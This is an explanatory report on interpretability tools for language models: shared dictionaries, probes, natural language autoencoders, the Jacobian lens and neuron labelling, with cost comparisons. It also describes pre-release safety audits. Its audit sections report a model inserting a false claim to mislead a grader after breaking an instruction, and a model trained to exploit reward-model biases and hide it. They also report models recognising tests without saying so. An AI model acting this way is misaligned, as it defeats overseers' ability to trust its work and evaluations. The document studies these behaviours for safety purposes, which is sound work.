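| Hunyuan-1.8B | From a different developer | 1.010 |

Two of the added models did slightly better with the shared dictionary than with their own. In the runs with reported times, adding a model took 45 to 67 minutes on one GPU.

A simple linear map, as in the rotation example, did much worse. The researchers mapped Qwen3.5-2B's activations into Qwen3-1.7B's coordinates, ran them through Qwen3-1.7B's encoder and decoder, and mapped the result back. This explained only 0.670 times as much variance as a dedicated dictionary. For Gemma, the figure was 0.692. These models therefore seem to differ by more than a change of axes, or at least by more than the fitted maps could correct.

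### Do the labels carry over?

An old label may not fit the new model even when reconstruction is good, so Ognev and colleagues also tested the labels. They sampled 100 latents, had a language model label them, and scored the labels on each of the original four models. They counted a label as clear if it scored at least 0.9 on a measure of how specific and unambiguous it was.

Most labels failed, with only 10.6% of the pairings of a label with a model reaching the threshold. Sharing the dictionary does not seem to be the cause, since the four dedicated dictionaries did no better, with between 4.1% and 10.2%. Because so few pairings passed, the evidence for transfer rests on a small number of labels. About 17% were clear in at least one model, and these had an average clarity of 0.850 across all four. For the remaining latents, the developer would have had no good label to transfer.

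A second test gave a more favourable result. The researchers labelled 90 latents separately for each of the four models, using only the passages that activated the latent most strongly in that model. All four labels described the same concept for 88 of the 90. But most of these latents came from a pool chosen partly because their activation strengths agreed across models, so they were more likely than average to share a meaning.

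The labels carry over less well as descriptions of what a latent does. The researchers gave each labelled latent one score for its connection to the text a model reads and another for its effect on the text the model writes. Between models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 on average and the output scores at 0.48. When the researchers amplified the same latent in two models and listed the 30 words it promoted most in each, the median overlap was only 0.19, though mismatched latents had zero overlap. Some of the disagreement comes from language. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

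In a smaller test, the researchers amplified 12 latents while the models wrote. The latent for geological layers pushed all four models towards that subject, but latents for specific tokens, such as the names of months, had no such effect in any model. An old label is therefore more reliable for detecting a concept in a new model than for changing the model's behaviour.

### A common space for activations

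Ognev and colleagues trained a full-sized encoder and decoder for each model. Kim, Mun and Han's *One Adapter Pair per Model* uses a smaller pair of adapters instead. Their system, the Universal Activation Bus, translates every model's activations into a common 3,072-dimensional space, where a single dictionary can serve all the models.

The system first rescales each model's activations so that no direction dominates. A linear adapter (a single matrix) then maps them into the common space, and a second adapter maps them back. All the models share two small networks that do further processing. Training rewards the system for three things: recovering each activation after a round trip, predicting one model's activation from another's, and placing different models' activations for the same text close together.

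The researchers trained the bus on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, then froze it and added OLMo-2-7B. They fitted OLMo's two adapters on 100,000 positions in text that the other models had also processed, using the average of those models' representations in the common space as the target. Given a passage's activation from one model, the system then picked out the same passage from 3,600 candidates in another model more than 99% of the time. The results were nearly as good with only 10,000 positions.

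Kim and colleagues also trained one dictionary in the common space without using OLMo. It has 32,768 latents, with 32 active at a time. For pairs of models processing the same text, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either. Pairs of the four original models scored between 0.59 and 0.61, which means that about 24 of the 32 active latents were the same. Pairs that included OLMo scored just as well.

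However, the common dictionary loses more information than separate ones. Putting its reconstructions back into the five models raised their prediction loss by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for dictionaries trained on each model alone. Kim and colleagues describe this as retaining 94% to 99% of the benefit of a separate dictionary, but they measure that benefit against the damage done by replacing the activation with zeros, which makes the result look better than it is, as with the 98.2% score for GPT-4.

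Probes, simple classifiers that detect one chosen property from an activation, transferred with less loss. The researchers trained them on the four original models and applied them to OLMo unchanged. On average, a probe scored a random positive example higher than a random negative one 95.9% of the time in OLMo, compared with 96.6% in the original models. The result for biased questions was weaker, at 85.3%. The bus could also connect other models to Qwen2.5-7B's natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in words.

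These results apply only to models that passed a screening test. For each of nine candidates, the researchers fitted a linear map between the candidate and Llama-3.2-3B and checked how often the map found the matching passage among 4,096. Four candidates passed, with success rates of at least 98.6%. The other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B) failed, with rates of no more than 4.7%.

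The test used only one kind of map at one layer, so the rejected models may still represent the same concepts. The *SharedSAE* experiments included a smaller Gemma 3 model, although they used a later layer and a much larger encoder. Still, a developer cannot assume that a new model will be compatible with a bus built for older ones.

The size of the common space also limits what the bus can preserve. After a round trip through that space, the explained variance was 0.98 for Llama-3.2-1B but only 0.59 for Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 numbers per activation. Model size alone does not explain the loss, because Falcon3-10B kept 0.97. A developer could enlarge the common space for wider models, but would then have to retrain the adapters and the dictionary, and the old labels might no longer fit.

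### Features that only one model has

Shared dictionaries are designed to find what models have in common, so they can make models look more alike than they are. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one trained separately, and concludes that standard crosscoders overestimate the shared structure when the two models' activations differ substantially.

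Jiralerspong and Bricken, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address this by reserving some latents for each model. Their crosscoder has a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B and a shared set $I_S$. Leaving out the offsets, the reconstructions are

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B.$$

A latent reserved for model A plays no part in reconstructing model B, so training cannot turn it into a shared one. On artificial data with known concepts, reserving latents this way found more of the concepts that only one model had. It usually also produced more false positives, either by treating shared concepts as exclusive or by finding latents that matched no concept. In every design tested, training picked up the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

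In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, a latent reserved for Qwen made it repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one reserved for Llama made it assert American superiority. A comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model found a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals over copyright. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. The researchers had not known about this difference beforehand, so the method can find differences that nobody thought to look for.

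But most of the reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so someone has to sort through them. The results also varied with the seed. The latent for the Party's positions appeared in all three runs of the main Llama and Qwen comparison, but the one for American superiority appeared in only two.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also distinguish representations that only one model has from concepts that only one model has. Llama may encode the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's. A list of latents reserved for a new model will therefore mix new concepts with familiar ones that the model represents in a new way.

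### Could a shared dictionary show what is new in a stronger model?

A safety team would mostly want to know what a stronger model can represent that its predecessors could not. A frozen dictionary is badly suited to this because it can describe the new model only with its existing latents, as with fine-tuned models. The procedure for adding a model reinforces this limitation by training the new encoder to select the same latents that the older models would.

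A gap in the catalogue is harder to notice when the stronger model represents a finer distinction than the older ones. Suppose the older models have one latent for errors in computer code, and the new model represents accidental bugs and deliberate backdoors separately. The old latent could fire on both. Its label would pass a test on ordinary code, where nearly all errors are accidental, and nothing in the catalogue would show that the new model distinguishes the two.

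The scores reported for added models cannot rule this out. The frozen dictionary explained about 2 percentage points less of the variance in Qwen3.5-2B's activations than a dedicated one did, and that gap is about 2,000 times the effect of the one-in-100,000 feature in the earlier calculation. A score above 1, like the Llama chat model's, does not rule it out either, because the dedicated dictionary could have missed the same feature.

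Ognev and colleagues looked for latents in their dictionary that responded in only one model. They could confirm just 24 out of 32,768, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma. The low count may be due more to the method than to the models, because a latent that helps to reconstruct four models reduces the training loss more than one that helps with a single model. Features found in only one model are therefore less likely to get a latent.

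One solution is to keep the shared dictionary and add a small private one for each new model. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this approach for CLIP, a model that connects images with text. The researchers froze the shared dictionary, trained a linear adapter for CLIP, and added a private decoder to capture what the shared dictionary missed. The shared dictionary still reconstructed CLIP's activations well, although it was trained without CLIP. For a language model, a developer could label the private latents and examine them first, as with the reserved latents in a crosscoder.

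Nobody seems to have tested a shared dictionary on a model much stronger than those used to build it. The models added to the *SharedSAE* dictionary were all about the same size as the original four. A developer could run a more informative test by training a known behaviour into the new model alone and checking whether the behaviour shows up in that model's private latents.

### What each added model still needs

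The methods differ in how much work each new model requires. The trained parameter counts in the table are for one layer of a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. The first two columns use the dictionary and common space from the original experiments.

| | SharedSAE | Universal Activation Bus | Crosscoder with reserved latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched positions in the experiments | 3.9 million | 100,000 | 100 million |
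| New parts to train | One encoder and one decoder | Two linear adapters | A whole crosscoder for each pair of models |
| Parameters to train | 270 million | 25 million | 2.1 billion |
| Labels that carry over | Those of the shared latents | Those of the shared latents | None automatically |
| New labels needed | None for the shared latents | None for the shared latents | At least the new model's reserved latents |
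| Main weakness | Misses what is new | Misses what is new and loses more detail | Many latents to sort through |

SharedSAE saves little on each training step, because the new encoder and decoder are as large as those of an ordinary dictionary. Most of its potential saving is in labelling, which was by far the largest cost in the earlier example. If the method worked equally well for all 32 layers of a model like Llama-3.1 8B, a developer could spend about $1,000 on training and $390 on checking a sample of the old labels. Adding private latents equal to 5% of the dictionary, and labelling and scoring them all, would cost about $8,600 more. The total would be about $10,000, compared with $173,000 for a new catalogue.

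The estimate leaves out tests of cause and effect, which the developer would have to repeat for any latent used to change the new model's behaviour. It also assumes that each layer of the new model has a suitable counterpart in the old ones. Both shared dictionaries cover only one layer per model, and models often have different numbers of layers. When Ognev and colleagues tried their method on a layer halfway through the models instead of one near the end, the results changed somewhat, so a developer would need to test each layer separately.

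To add a model to either system, the developer also needs the old models' activations on the same text as the new model's. Storing these would take about 120 GB for the four models and one layer in the *SharedSAE* experiments. A company can easily store this for its own models, but it could not build a dictionary with a competitor's closed model unless the competitor supplied the activations.

The largest model in these dictionary experiments, GPT-OSS-20B, has about 20 billion parameters, and the two shared dictionaries cover only models with up to about 7 billion. No test of a shared dictionary on a production-scale model is publicly known. The $10,000 estimate is therefore a reason to run such a test, but developers of large models cannot rely on it for budgeting.

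## Reading a model without a learned dictionary

A developer can also study a model's activations without training a dictionary. Probes test for one chosen property, natural language autoencoders describe an activation in sentences, and the Jacobian lens lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Some researchers want to go back to reading the model's own neurons. The argument from cost depends partly on how a catalogue compares with these simpler methods.

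### Probes

To build a probe for French text, a developer collects passages, marks each one as French or not, and runs them through the subject model. The developer then fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

comes out close to 1 when the activation $x$ is from a French passage and close to 0 otherwise. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an even simpler version, in which researchers average the activations on text about a concept and use the average as the direction.

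For one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, a probe has 4,097 parameters, while a dictionary of 131,072 latents has about 1.07 billion. If the developer uses 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, one GPU can run them through the model in about five minutes at the harvesting speed Goodfire achieved, for roughly 25 cents. A language model could label the passages for about $5 at the prices given earlier. People would need 83 hours at 30 seconds a passage, making their time the main cost. The finished probe needs about 8,000 operations per token, compared with 1.1 billion to score every latent in the dictionary.

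A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the feature it was meant to detect. Suppose the first number in an activation represents French and the second represents legal language. The French examples are all contracts, with an average activation of (2, 2), and the others are all English recipes, with an average of (0, 0). The direction between the averages weights both numbers equally, so the probe adds them and labels any total above 2 as French. It classifies every training example correctly, but it labels an English contract at (0, 3) as French and misses a French recipe at (1.5, 0).

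Astral Codex Ten adds that a model may represent one concept in several directions, such as one for cats as pets and another for cats in biology, so a probe trained on one may miss the other. Probes also become unreliable if a developer penalises the model during training whenever the probe fires. If the concept helps the model do its task, training can move the concept to a direction the probe does not cover.

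### Do dictionaries make better classifiers?

A developer with a dictionary can train a classifier on the strengths of its latents instead of the raw activation. If the latents match real concepts, the classifier might need fewer examples or work better on new kinds of text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification datasets, under conditions such as scarce examples, wrong labels and test text unlike the training text. Classifiers built on latents performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

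In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result and lowered the priority of its fundamental research on SAEs. Ordinary probes had done better than classifiers built on SAE latents at detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. Dictionaries trained on chat text closed only about half the gap. The team concluded that probes need little compute and work very well, and suspected that the field had put too much effort into SAEs.

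Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December. The two decisions are compatible, because the negative result came from a task where the researchers already knew what to detect, and the team had said it would keep SAEs among its tools. A published suite is more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label, and few outside researchers could afford to make their own.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, however, found that classifiers using latents beat probes on raw activations when little computation was available at run time. When more was available, it recommended describing the monitoring task to the model in a prompt and probing the activations that followed. A dictionary therefore sometimes helps a little with a concept chosen in advance, but that benefit is hard to justify at a price thousands of times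 higher.

### Describing an activation in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like an SAE with text in the middle instead of a list of latent strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's models. Each has two parts, which both start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and turns it back into an activation $R(z)$. Training minimises

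$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients cannot pass through a choice of words. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, each description receives a reward of $-\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$, and training makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely.

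This loss does not require readable text, so the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages that produced the activations. This gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early runs without the summaries, the descriptions sometimes became garbled even as explained variance rose. The finished NLAs showed little sign of a hidden code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly.

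For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. The table compares this with training a dictionary of 131,072 latents for one layer of the same model on 1.28 billion tokens, at the earlier prices. The NLA figure leaves out the first stage of training on summaries.

| | Labelled dictionary | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Computing to set it up | $390 | $1,700 |
| Writing and scoring labels | $5,400 | None |
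| Reading a million activations | 1 cent | $2,500 |

The NLA takes less work to set up because it has no features to label. But it writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so the dictionary takes less work overall after about 1.6 million activations, or 160 transcripts of 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use the NLA to describe every token in a transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens, let alone every token of a training run.

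### What NLAs find and what they make up

An NLA can reveal a concept that nobody was looking for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the prompt gave any plausible hint of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found English translations of foreign prompts paired with responses still in the original language. To use a probe, someone would first have had to think of testing for the user's supposed native language.

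The descriptions also have some connection to what the model does next. When Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description of one activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" in about half of its attempts, although some of the endings were odd.

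However, NLAs produce false claims at a substantial rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one output included the name of a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme of a text were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Further training did not make false claims noticeably rarer. Researchers can also test a claim by deleting it and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse, but this test is weak for a single claim.

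All these checks use statements about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. A statement about the model's internal processing, such as that it represents a task as a likely test, has no known correct answer to compare it with. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. It could also miss information that a model cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to state the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

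Asking a direct question does not solve this. The researchers also trained verbalizers as activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation. Rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%, and the oracles gave confident false answers that were harder to recognise because the question suggests what a plausible answer looks like. Preparing an oracle by training it to reproduce the tokens before the activation was simpler than NLA training, often worked as well, and took less computation.

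### An auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with SAEs on a model whose hidden flaw was known. Other Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, in reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal it. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the root cause of the model's odd habits, which meant showing that the model had learned that these habits exploited known errors in reward models.

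Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help, with or without that access. They had latents for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The Tunisian technology site Noqta puts the success rate at 12% to 15% with NLAs and under 3% with the other tools. If each run has a 12% chance and the runs are independent, eight runs have a 64% chance of at least one success, but someone still has to recognise which of the eight reports is right.

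The comparison was fair in that both tools were trained on general text without the invented study. But the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its initial weights already contained knowledge of the study, and the SAE's did not. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. When the agents could search the pretraining text alone, they found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA did not help further.

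The game is therefore stronger evidence that NLAs can suggest a cause than that they can replace a catalogue. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, and audits would often fail even with an NLA.

### The Jacobian lens

A cheaper method takes its labels from the subject model's vocabulary. A model's final step multiplies the last activation by a matrix $W_U$ to score every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, an older technique, applies this step to an activation from a middle layer. It often produces nonsense in early layers, because the later layers it skips change the coordinates before the final step.

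The Jacobian lens corrects for the change. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's researchers measured how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ affects the final activations at the same token and later ones, then averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t, \qquad \text{scores} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

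Here $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the text, norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A small invented case shows the effect. Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), the later layers turn that into (0, 1), and the final step reads (0, 1) as "spider" and (1, 0) as "web". The logit lens reads the middle activation as "web". The Jacobian lens uses

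$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and reads it as "spider".

Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) shows the same pattern in a real model, Gemma 3 4B. Given the start of a sentence about "the animal that spins webs", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens listed "spider" only after layer 26. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the concept also affected the answer. When asked how many legs the animal has, the model answered 8, but it answered 6 after researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant".

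The method needs one square matrix per layer instead of a trained dictionary. The matrix gives each token in the vocabulary a direction, and the token serves as that direction's name. Llama-3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the lens would supply nearly as many named directions per layer as the dictionary in the worked example has latents. A plain implementation runs one backward pass for each of the 4,096 numbers in the final activation, and the same passes produce the matrices for all layers. With 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, this takes about $8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or roughly 20 GPU-hours and $60.

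The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can express together. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once. According to Hugging Face, they explain at most about 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would. This small part strongly influences tasks that need several steps of reasoning. But when the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still held normal conversations and wrote grammatical text. As Anthropic acknowledges, this suggests that most of what a model does happens outside the J-space.

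The lens therefore misses anything the model represents in a form it is not ready to put into words. It also works poorly for concepts that take several tokens to name, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The directions are also imprecise tools for controlling the model. Swapping the direction for one concept with that for another, such as France with China, produced the matching new answer in 76 of 192 trials at ordinary strength and 101 at double strength. In models deliberately trained to have flaws, the lens did bring up words related to those flaws, including "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. An investigator can use such words to decide where to look, but still has to find out what the model is doing.

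### Going back to neurons

Dictionaries became popular because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for this, some of which he had helped produce. A 2020 paper he co-wrote used an image-model neuron that fired on both cats and cars as a standard example of polysemanticity. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, which appear in both pointed cat faces and cars seen from the front. It also fires on the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. A 30 October revision of the essay, described in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

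Cammarata looks for one description that covers everything a neuron fires on, rather than a list of nouns. One language-model neuron fired on "pr", some Bengali text and strings of encoded characters. The Bengali and the encoded strings turned out to be "pr" words too, once translated and decoded. He explains many of the neurons that still seem mixed by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings as training proceeds. A neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

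If he is right, researchers could use the neurons as they are. The newsletter thezvi quotes his preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B: about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each side counts as a pole.) These figures look like a huge advance on earlier ones, including those for GPT-2 XL in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, but they measure different things:

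| Model and year | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 0.3% of neurons | An automatic label scored at least 0.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 1.7% of neurons | Cammarata's team could interpret the neuron |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | About 70% of 500 sampled neurons | One main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | About 90% of poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

As thezvi notes, the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. In the 2023 scoring, a neuron with one clear function could fail if GPT-4's label predicted its activity badly. The 2026 figures are based on whether someone could identify one main function, so a neuron could pass even if no short label predicted its activity well. Sampling error is a smaller problem, at about 4 percentage points either way for 500 neurons. Cammarata could make the comparison much fairer by scoring new labels for those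 neurons with the 2023 test.

Without such a test, a reader can easily find a theme after the fact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* defends the idea with an imaginary neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The Italy label would be convincing if the neuron also fired on Italian coffee machines but did not fire on German sports cars. Otherwise the theme might be a coincidence.

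Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that understanding each neuron would fully explain a model, since a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a harmful plan when it fires together with one for socks. Llama-3.1 8B has about 918,000 neuron poles, which form about 420 billion possible pairs, so nobody could check every combination.

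Goodfire has promised a companion paper with more detail, and no independent replication of the 90% estimate is publicly known. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as learned dictionaries, which supports part of the case. Their finding suggests researchers can trace a computation through neurons without involving many more units than they would with an SAE. But such tracing is possible whether or not each neuron has a single meaning.

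Neurons need no training, and the model fixes the set, so a different random seed can't produce a different one. But they still need labels. At the earlier prices, labelling and scoring every neuron pole in Llama-3.1 8B would cost about $37,000, compared with $172,000 for the dictionary suite. For Llama-3.1 405B, the neurons would cost $550,000 and the suite $675,000, a saving of only about a fifth. A developer also can't add neurons to cover rarer concepts, and would have to look for those in combinations of neurons.

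### What a new model requires

How much work each tool needs for a new model depends largely on what its labels describe. A catalogue's labels describe latents, so they are in doubt whenever the latents change, while a probe's labels describe passages of text, which stay the same from one model to the next. The costs below are for a model the size of Llama-3.1 8B, except the NLA's, which is for Gemma 3 27B.

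| Tool | Source of the labels | Work for a separately trained model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Marked passages | Run the passages again and refit | 25 cents per property |
| NLA | Written for each activation | Train both parts again, for one layer | $1,700 |
| Jacobian lens | The model's vocabulary | Compute the matrices again | $60 |
| Neurons | Written for each neuron | Label every neuron again | $37,000 |

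A developer with marked passages for 500 properties could refit all the probes for about $125 or reuse the old ones through adapters like those in the previous section. The developer should still test each probe on fresh examples, because a new model may represent a property differently in contexts that the passages do not cover.

When the new model is a further-trained version of the old one, the old tool may still work. Neurons keep their positions, so a developer could start by rechecking a sample of their labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs transferred well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they did not study this carefully. But in their auditing game, the NLA whose output named the hidden flaw had started as a copy of the flawed model. An NLA carried over from an earlier version would lack whatever the model had learned since, and nobody has shown that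 it would describe a new flaw equally well.

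## Interpretability as a routine safety check

Anthropic already examines the internals of its models before releasing them, and Google DeepMind runs probes on requests to its Gemini models. The probes are fairly close to a routine check. Audits before release look affordable too, but nobody knows how often they would miss a serious flaw.

### What would make a check routine

A check counts as routine here if it meets four requirements:

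1. It finishes early enough for the result to change the release decision.
2. People who did not invent it can repeat it and reach the same conclusion.
3. The developer can afford it for every release.
4. It has a known miss rate, which is the share of flaws of a given kind that it fails to find.

Researchers can measure a safety check's miss rate only on flaws they already know exist, so they usually train flaws into a model and count how many the check finds.

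The requirements apply differently to audits and monitoring. Investigators audit a model before release to find flaws in the model itself, and they can spend days on a few hundred conversations and use slow tools. Monitoring checks each request or response for harm while people use the model. It must add very little computation, and because nearly all requests are harmless, it must rarely raise false alarms.

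### What Anthropic's audits have found

Developers publish a system card describing the testing of each major model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company trained a new sparse autoencoder for this model, on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. It used a snapshot from post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining, and confirmed that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. Anthropic therefore trained a new autoencoder for the model but not for every snapshot. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes the same approach.

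An automated system then searched the dictionary for latents that matched preselected concepts, such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested. Anthropic tracked these latents on a fraction of the post-training transcripts, and Claude filtered the flagged transcripts for concerning cases. *Section 4b*, from the same online summary, describes a similar search on Mythos Preview. To find the latents, the system wrote pairs of texts with and without each concept. A developer could train probes on the same pairs, so this part of the audit may not have needed a dictionary.

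The audit also traced circuits and used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which the card calls activation oracles. Together, the tools explained several odd behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the tools showed |
|---|---|
| A rigged tool returned 492, but the model reported the result as 491 | The model had already worked out 491 from the question. Latents for deception fired only once it had given that answer. |
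| The model calculated 24 but kept writing 48 | It had apparently memorised 48 from a training problem with the wrong answer marked as correct. |
| In some training episodes, the model's reasoning sounded distressed | A latent for panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, including many with no visible distress. |

In the first case, the latents for deception initially suggested that the model meant to mislead the user. Tracing the circuit gave a more innocent explanation, although the model seemed to register afterwards that its report was false. An investigator who only looked up the active latents could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

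The Mythos Preview audit found a clearer case of deception. Despite instructions not to use macros, the model used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA described this line as a trick to mislead the grader, while the model's written reasoning did not mention a grader. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card also has sections on destructive actions and covering up wrongdoing.

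Anthropic had made a similar discovery in 2025, when it compared the latents of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different stages of post-training and found a large increase in representations of being tested. When it repeated the comparison on Opus 4.6, it found nothing particularly concerning.

These findings have had little visible effect on release decisions. Anthropic concluded that the problems in Opus 4.6 were not serious enough to change its deployment assessment. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, it restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's cybersecurity abilities rather than these findings. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, despite reporting interpretability evidence that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. There appears to be no publicly known case of an interpretability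 finding alone stopping a release.

The Opus 4.6 card also says little about cost. It gives the dictionary's layer and the training stage, but not the dictionary's size, the number of training tokens or the GPU-hours. Anthropic mentions "hundreds of hours of expert time" for the whole alignment assessment, which also included behavioural tests and a review of training data, but doesn't say how much of that time went to interpretability.

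### Unspoken test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Testers can count how often it writes that it suspects a test, but it may recognise one without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore applied an NLA to Opus 4.6 in seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of the test if the NLA's description of any of those tokens mentioned one.

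In 10 of the 16 evaluations, the method flagged the model as aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%), which the researchers treated as roughly the level of background noise.

That background level is uncertain, however. A count of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so an evaluation just above 5% may be no different from ordinary use. The counting rule also magnifies small errors. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentions a test, and the errors are independent, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake is

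$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%.$$

Other checks suggest that the method detects something real. When the researchers rewrote the prompts for eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the model's measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in every one. It also rose and fell as expected when they strengthened or weakened the model's representation of being tested. But the percentages are useful mainly for comparing evaluations. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's written remarks showed it in.

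The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a similar pattern from behaviour alone. Given two conversations, Opus 4.6 correctly identified the evaluation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0%.

Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affected behaviour. Its researchers took pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation, subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, and suppressed that direction in the model. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, while blackmail stayed near zero. Anthropic notes that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so the model wouldn't necessarily behave worse in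 real use. The experiment addressed one of the audit's most important questions with only a few pairs of prompts.

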